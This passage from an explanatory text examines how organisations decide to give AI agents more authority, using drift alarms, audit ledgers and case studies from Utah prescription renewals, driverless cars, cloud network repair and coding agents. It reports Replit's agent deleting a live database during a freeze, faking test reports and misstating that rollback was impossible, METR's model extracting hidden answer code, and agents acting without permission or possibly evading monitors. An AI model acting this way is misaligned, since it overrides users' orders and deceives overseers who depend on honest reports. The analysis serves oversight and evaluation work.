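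A retailer can keep using a model after another overtakes it at the top of an index, because it doesn't need the world's best model to judge cracked kettles. It can keep one version for as long as the supplier offers it and accept that competitors may have a better one. Before upgrading, it can run the new version in shadow mode while the old one continues to work. The retailer has to pay for both during that time, but the new version will have its own record before the switch. A company that installs every new model as it appears will probably never have a long enough record of any of them.

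### When the tasks change

An unchanged agent can become less reliable when its mix of work changes. The hypothetical agent with an error rate of 0.5% on simple claims and 20% on electronics had an overall rate of about 1.5% when electronics made up 5% of its work. If that share rose to 30% after Christmas, its overall rate would be 6.4%, even with the same error rate on each kind of claim. A retailer that records each kind separately can calculate the new overall rate in advance from the expected mix.

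An agent's past record can't predict how well it will handle types of claims that the record doesn't contain. A thousand correct decisions on kettle claims would show that the agent can read an order and apply a policy, but not that it can detect a swapped serial number on a $900 laptop. A laptop claim may also involve missing parts and a customer with much more to gain from lying.

An incident in July 2025 is often described as a sudden failure after a good record. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs code from a user's descriptions. According to SaaStr, after nine days of use the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. Replit's chief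 executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable (Fortune, 2025).

Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, writes that the agent "performed well enough" for eight days, but Lemkin's posts from the time describe something worse. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates his first serious complaint to 17 July, the eighth day, when he wrote that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and lying about a test. His post about the deletion, which The Stack reproduces, is from 18 July. Huang also says the agent invented 4,000 users to hide the damage, but The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) lists the fictional users as a separate error.

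A ledger with independently checked outcomes would therefore have contained a reason to demote the agent a day before the deletion, while one based on the agent's own test reports might have shown nothing wrong.

Even eight good days would have been poor evidence, because building features is a different task from leaving a live database alone during a freeze. SaaStr explains that one database served both development and live use, which Lemkin hadn't realised. Replit responded by separating the development and live databases and keeping the agent out of the live one by default, a protection that doesn't depend on the agent's record. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but the platform's rollback function worked when he tried it.

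### An alarm for drift

Some changes arrive gradually, as when customers learn which photographs the agent accepts. Weber and Taneja look for such drift by tracking an agent's quality scores over a rolling window of recent outputs. A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, instead adds up small excesses of errors until they become too large to ignore. If *xₜ* is the number of errors an auditor finds in week *t*, the running total is

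*Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)*

where *S₀* is zero and *k* is an allowance between the number of errors expected from a good agent and from a bad one. The alarm sounds when *Sₜ* reaches a threshold *h*. The total never falls below zero, so a long good period can't build up credit that would hide a later decline.

Suppose the invented refund agent has earned promotion and an auditor checks 20 random claims a week. The auditor would find an average of 0.2 errors a week at an error rate of 1%, and one a week at 5%. The manager sets *k* at 0.5 and *h* at 3.

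| Week | Errors in 20 claims | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0.5, raised to zero | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0.5, raised to zero | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 2 | 1.0 + 2 − 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.5 + 1 − 0.5 | 3.0: alarm |

No single week looks alarming, but the last four contain five errors in 80 claims. With these settings, an agent whose error rate had risen to 5% would trigger the alarm after an average of about six weeks, or 127 audited claims. A rule that demotes the agent for four errors in a window of 100 claims would react about as fast. But over 4,000 audited claims, the alarm has about a 25% chance of going off for an agent whose error rate is still 1%, compared with 52% for the window rule.

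The alarm is slow to detect smaller changes. If the error rate rose only to 2%, the alarm would take about a year on average to go off, because the expected 0.4 errors a week are fewer than the allowance. A lower allowance would catch this sooner but cause more false alarms. The total includes only errors the auditor finds, so a new kind of fraud that leaves no trace in the file wouldn't affect it. The retailer can also watch the inputs, such as the average claim value, the share of electronics and the number of claims per customer. These figures are available the same day and need no adjudicator, although a change in them doesn't prove that the agent has got worse.

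### When the measure becomes the target

A promotion rule gives people a reason to improve the score without improving the work. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know the rule. If the software team tries ten sets of instructions and keeps the one with the fewest corrections, it may choose the one that leads the agent to write the most persuasive summaries for clerks.

Selecting agents by their past records may also favour one that escalates more, since leaving the hard claims to clerks improves its record on the claims it handles itself. Escalating hard claims is good behaviour, and it is reasonable to promote an agent for it as long as the agent keeps doing it. The manager should therefore ask for a new record if anyone loosens the instructions on escalation.

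A count of completed tasks can also hide broken rules, as it did with the assistants that ran errands. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents acting for patients, agents achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs. In 254 of those 921, they broke at least one procedural rule, most often by acting without a necessary permission.

The clearest example of a score that depends on how the scorer treats cheating comes from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR counted it as cheating to exploit a bug in the test environment or use a method the task had ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating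 more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Leaving out the suspicious runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so it was not a neutral compromise. Whoever keeps a ledger should decide before anyone sees the totals that a forbidden shortcut counts as a failure, and should keep the details so that others can rescore it.

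The scorer also has to detect the shortcut, and a model may behave well only while it is observed. METR was somewhat reassured because Sol's misconduct was fairly overt and OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents. It warned that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

### When the ledger trains the agent

The ledger is also a tempting source of training data, since every correction shows what the agent should have done. In the Digital Apprentice, Weber and Taneja turn each correction into a preference pair, which consists of the request, the reviewer's preferred answer and the rejected answer. If a clerk changed a $34 refund to $20, the pair would record that $20 was better than $34 for that claim. Pairs from human corrections have a weight of 1, while pairs ranked by the software itself have a weight between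 0.2 and 0.5.

The agent can learn from these pairs in two ways. The software can add pairs that resemble a new request to the prompt as examples. This takes effect within hours and is easy to undo because the model doesn't change. Once enough pairs have accumulated, developers can also train the model on them, either using only the preferred answers or through direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Weber and Taneja would reject an update that lowers the quality scores, but they leave the number of pairs needed to future work.

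Errors in the ledger carry over into the lessons an agent learns from it. In the invented audit of the original configuration, clerks were wrong in 6 of their 30 corrections, so a fifth of the pairs would have taught the agent to do the wrong thing. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that false lessons can also be hard to correct, because an agent that wrongly concludes that an approach always fails will stop trying it and never find out that it can work. For example, a refund agent that learned to refuse every claim without a delivery scan would never pay such a claim, so no payment could prove the lesson wrong. The paper recommends checking lessons against outside evidence and letting unconfirmed ones expire.

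Once an entry has been used to correct an agent, it is no longer independent evidence that the agent has learned. Suppose the software team adds the five errors from the 505 audited claims to the prompt, with the correct answers, then replays all 505 and the agent gets every one right. On a fresh random sample, that result would put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.6%. That bound doesn't apply here, because the prompt contains the answers to the only five claims the agent had got wrong. The replay shows that the added examples didn't cause errors on the other 500 claims, but it doesn't show whether the agent would avoid similar errors on claims it hasn't seen.

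The retailer can prevent this by setting aside a random fifth of its entries as a test set before anyone uses the ledger for training. Related claims have to go in the same set. If the kettle claim is in the training set and the other claim with the same photograph is in the test set, the agent may recognise the picture instead of learning to detect copies. The test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. A team that tries twenty versions on it and keeps the best will have chosen that version partly because it happened to do well on those claims, even if none of them appeared in a prompt.

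Claims that arrive after the configuration is final make a better test, because nobody could have trained the agent on them. But an agent that receives new examples every day never has a final configuration. Its record combines results from hundreds of slightly different versions, and the latest may be better or worse than the average. The retailer could collect corrections as they arise but give them to the agent in batches, perhaps once a quarter, and audit the updated agent as a new version each time. The agent would repeat some known mistakes for a few weeks longer, so clerks should keep reviewing the kinds of claim where those mistakes occur.

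## Cases in which agents were given more authority

The table compares five cases in which an organisation, a regulator or a user had to decide how much an automated system could do alone. In two of them, the system had gained no new authority as of the latest account.

| Case | Record kept | Threshold | Who decides | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription renewals, Utah | Physicians' agreement with the software; complaints and reported harm | 250 patients reviewed, with no pass mark | State AI office | Nothing in the first seven months |
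| Driverless cars, California | Test miles, disengagements, crashes | A separate permit for each stage | Two state agencies | Paid rides without a driver; one company lost its permits |
| Network repairs, a cloud provider | Five measures of performance | Unpublished | Software | Agents repair common faults alone |
| Scientific computing, PegasusAI | Failed runs and what followed | None yet | The platform's developers | Nothing |
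| Programming, Claude Code | Approval settings and interruptions | None | Each user | More sessions run without approval |

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, a health technology company, has software that renews existing prescriptions. A patient proves their identity, photographs the label on their medicine and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other drugs. The software then recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a treatment, change one or renew a controlled substance.

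The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, reduces physician review of the software's prescription renewals in stages. Physicians check every decision before it takes effect for the first 250 patients in total, and after it takes effect for the next 1,000. They then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described a much stricter requirement, in which physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine before the software handled that class alone.

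If physicians found no errors in 250 independent cases, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 1.2%. That figure would apply only to the mix of medicines those patients took. The programme covers about 190 drugs, from vitamin D to blood thinners, so 250 patients would average little more than one per drug. The contract sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, and reviewing 250 prescriptions in each class would have taken at least 2,250 reviews.

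The 250 is also only a number of patients to review. The contract lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no minimum score that the software must reach on any of them to pass the first phase. One of these measures, the share of requests the software approves, would rise if the software became less careful. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) makes "consistent safety" a condition for the second phase without defining the term.

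Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results for the first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

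This second review could raise the software's score but not lower it, because it covered only the renewals that the first physician had questioned. It couldn't reveal errors among the 91% that the first physician had accepted. A fairer check would also have sent the second physician a random sample of accepted renewals. Both physicians also judged each case on the information the software had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem that its questions hadn't covered.

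Suppose the first 250 patients produced 180 recommended renewals, including five (about 3%) that neither physician accepted. The upper bound on the rate of unacceptable renewals would then be about 5.8%, nearly five times the bound for 250 cases with no unacceptable renewals.

Physicians considered 31% of the software's clinical escalations overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The 91% and 97% figures wouldn't apply to the extra renewals, because the old configuration had left those to physicians.

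About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical licensing board, adds that physicians agreed with the software as often as with each other, and that an independent evaluation had begun.

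Agreement between physicians is a useful baseline, but two physicians and the software can all make the same mistake. The American College of Physicians argued in a letter to the board that agreement rates alone don't establish that the software is safe to use independently. Outcomes would be better evidence. The contract requires Doctronic to report any harm it learns of, but a patient who is hospitalized may never tell the company.

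The state's AI office decides whether the pilot advances, and it can end the contract at any time for any reason. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) only advises, and it complained in April that it had learned of the agreement too late. Eleven of its 14 members called for an immediate suspension. The state refused the next day because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, though it later formed a joint working group with the board.

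Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, so it had produced no evidence about renewals without prior review. The plan for the second phase is also unclear, because Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample but the contract requires physicians to review all 1,000 patients' renewals. If reviewers found no errors, 1,000 cases would put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.3%, and 100 cases would put it at 3%.

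The contract also affects who is held responsible for errors. The state promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the software authorised, as long as the physician had no direct contact with the patient. This protects physicians from being blamed for decisions they did not control. Patients can still sue Doctronic, but Michelle Mello of Stanford finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's summary of her commentary.

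Utah's newer pilots have changed some of these terms. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes software from Nolla Health that prescribes eight topical acne treatments. A physician reviews prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients, weekly for the next 400, and then at least 10% of them each month. A hundred cases without errors would leave an upper bound of 3% on the error rate, which is easier to accept when the most likely harm is dry or peeling skin. The licensing board also chose the physician who oversees the reviews, so the company doesn't control them entirely.

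Another of the new pilots, from August AI, renews prescriptions much as Doctronic does. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the pilot covers only stable adults on long-term medicines that aren't controlled substances. HealthDay reports that August AI needs the regulators' written approval before it reduces human oversight. This makes the regulators responsible for the decision to grant more autonomy, whereas no one is clearly responsible when autonomy increases after a set number of patients.

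### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them for public use. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

The best-known record from the testing stage is the number of disengagements, which are occasions when the technology fails or the safety driver has to take over. Companies report them to the DMV each year. Critics object that a company can lower its count by testing on quiet roads, and that companies differ in which events they report. The count also falls if a driver hesitates to intervene. The measure stops working once a car gains the authority to drive without a safety driver, because nobody is at the wheel to take over.

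The DMV's 2025 draft rules proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars. This would prevent a company from advancing with almost no experience, but meeting the minimum would be little evidence of safety. RAND calculated that a company would need 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, 78 times the proposed minimum, to show that its cars match human drivers.

California has also withdrawn authority after a single event. In August 2023, the commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco at any hour. That October, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Three weeks after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.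 A regulator that relies on a company's own account of a crash has the same problem as a retailer that lets the software team keep the ledger, because the record comes from people with a stake in the result.

Crash rates are a more direct measure of safety. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Waymo's driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same cities. The researchers work for Waymo, although the paper is peer-reviewed. The 56.7 million miles are about a fifth of the 275 million miles without a death that RAND's calculation requires, so the study supports a much firmer conclusion about injuries than about deaths.

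*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) found more mixed results. It estimated that automated vehicles were less likely to crash than human-driven ones in most situations, but about five times as likely at dawn or dusk and twice as likely while turning. The study used crash records without the miles driven in each condition, so these figures are not crash rates per mile. Its data came from several companies and included cars with safety drivers, while the Waymo study covered one company's cars with nobody at the wheel.

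Both studies are evidence about the cars, but neither compares companies that advanced under different permit rules, so they can't show whether California's stages select safe cars better than another system would.

### Network repairs at a cloud provider

In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), Malik, who works on networking for Microsoft's Azure cloud service, describes AI agents that repair faults in a large cloud provider's network. One agent classifies a fault, another plans the repair, a third carries it out and a fourth checks whether the network has recovered. If it hasn't, the software reverses the repair.

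The system has five autonomy levels:

- **Level 0:** agents suggest repairs and engineers carry them out.
- **Level 1:** agents carry out repairs that an engineer has approved.
- **Level 2:** agents act alone and engineers review the repairs afterwards.
- **Level 3:** agents handle approved kinds of incident without any human involvement.
- **Level 4:** agents can also revise their own procedures.

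Promotion depends on five measures: the share of incidents resolved correctly without human intervention, the time taken, the share of actions that were wrong or unnecessary, how often the software reversed a repair, and how often people overrode the agents. The agents have to meet a threshold on every measure for a minimum period. Malik doesn't give the thresholds, the period or the number of incidents required.

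Promotion to a higher autonomy level could improve the agents' record on some of these measures even if the agents didn't change. At level 1 an engineer approves every repair, so strictly speaking the agents never resolve an incident without human intervention. At level 3 nobody is involved, so the override rate should fall to zero regardless of repair quality. Repairs also get faster once the agents stop waiting for approval.

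The rules for withdrawing authority are stronger. If too many repairs of one kind fail within a set time, a "circuit breaker" automatically lowers the agents' level for that kind of incident. If failures rise across the whole network, every agent can go back to only giving advice. This can happen quickly because the software checks the network's health after each repair, whereas a retailer may wait weeks to learn that a refund was wrong. The count could still miss faults that appear after the monitoring period.

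Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90% of well-understood incidents without help, in minutes instead of hours. They take unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases, and no customer has noticed the effects. A 5% rate would be too high for the refund manager, but it is easier to accept when software can undo the action and limits how many devices one action can affect. Without the number of incidents, nobody can calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious harm.

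The comparison of repair times may also overstate the agents' advantage, because they work alone on the best-understood incidents, which engineers probably fix faster too. Malik doesn't compare promoted kinds of incident with similar ones that stayed at a lower level, or test whether other thresholds would have worked better. The paper therefore evaluates the repair system as a whole but not the promotion rule. Level 4 needs its own evaluation, because an agent that rewrites its procedures changes the configuration on which its promotion was based.

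### Approval retained on PegasusAI

No class of action on PegasusAI has reached autopilot yet. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes its evidence as observational. Its case studies include a reconstruction of the Event Horizon Telescope's image of a black hole, which failed twice before it ran without errors. The reconstruction shows that scientists and agents can complete difficult work on the platform, but not how often the agents are wrong.

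The platform has begun to collect more useful evidence. When a computing job fails, it opens a record of whether the user asked the assistant for help, whether they reran the job and how the rerun ended. It then asks the user whether the assistant's suggestion fixed the problem. Thareja and colleagues had no answers to analyse when they wrote the paper.

Those answers will help measure how well the assistant repairs failures, but they won't be enough to justify autopilot. A job that finishes with the wrong scientific result never opens a record, and a user may say that a suggestion worked because the job ran, without checking the result. The platform also runs each agent under its user's identity. This makes a person answerable for every job, but the scheduler's log alone doesn't show which work was the agent's and which was the user's, so a ledger would need to record this.

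### Coding agents and experienced users

Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* shows users giving an agent more authority without any formal test. New users of Claude Code used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.

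Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures fit that explanation, but they don't show that the users' trust was justified. Users who no longer get approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop it, so interruptions could rise even if users noticed fewer mistakes. A user may also interrupt a correct action after changing their mind. Calculating the share of mistakes that users caught would require knowing how many of the agent's actions were wrong.

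The comparison between new and experienced users may also be skewed because people who had bad experiences stopped using the product long before their 750th session, leaving those already inclined to trust it. Experienced users may give the agent different work, too. A company could partly correct for these problems by following the same people over time and comparing similar tasks, though it would still have to check the results.

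Full auto-approval also gives an agent much more authority than promotion for one task class. A user who turns it on because they trust the agent to edit tests may also let it delete files in the same session. In Anthropic's August experiment, paid testers let most dangerous commands through. This is a reason to doubt manual approval, but it doesn't show that users know when to turn manual approval off.

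### What a controlled evaluation would need

In the medical, network and programming cases, the main measure depends on people reviewing or interrupting the system. That measure becomes less informative or disappears when the system starts to act alone. An evaluation therefore needs an outcome that evaluators can measure the same way before and after the system gains authority, such as crashes per mile or adjudicated errors.

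The evaluation also needs a comparison group. The invented retailer could randomly assign refund claims to the agent alone or to the agent with a clerk's approval, keeping the agent's configuration the same in both groups. An adjudicator would judge every result without knowing which group it came from. The retailer should also record delays, staff time and the worst errors, because unattended refunds might be slightly less accurate but reach customers days sooner.

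Suppose the true error rate is 1% in both groups, and the manager wants to rule out an increase of more than one percentage point. The retailer would need about 1,220 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of doing so at 95% confidence. Collecting those claims would take about seven months, and adjudicating them would take about 400 hours. Even a trial of that size would provide very little evidence about rare, severe harm, so the payment limits would have to stay in place throughout.

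The best way to randomise depends on the case. Utah could randomly assign eligible renewals to review before or after the pharmacy receives them. Physicians outside Doctronic could then examine the results and follow the patients for at least 90 days, the length of the longest renewal. The cloud provider could promote similar kinds of incident in a random order and compare those already promoted with those still waiting. Anthropic could randomly give new users different default settings, which would avoid comparing people who had chosen their own.

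These trials would measure the effect of giving one system more authority. Testing a promotion rule is harder, because the organisation also has to know how the agents it refused would have performed. If every agent that passes does well, the rule may be good, or it may be blocking many agents that would have done equally well. The organisation could run the refused agents in shadow mode and adjudicate their recommendations, or let a few chosen at random act alone on tasks where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. It would have to publish its thresholds before the trial began, which neither Utah nor Malik has done.
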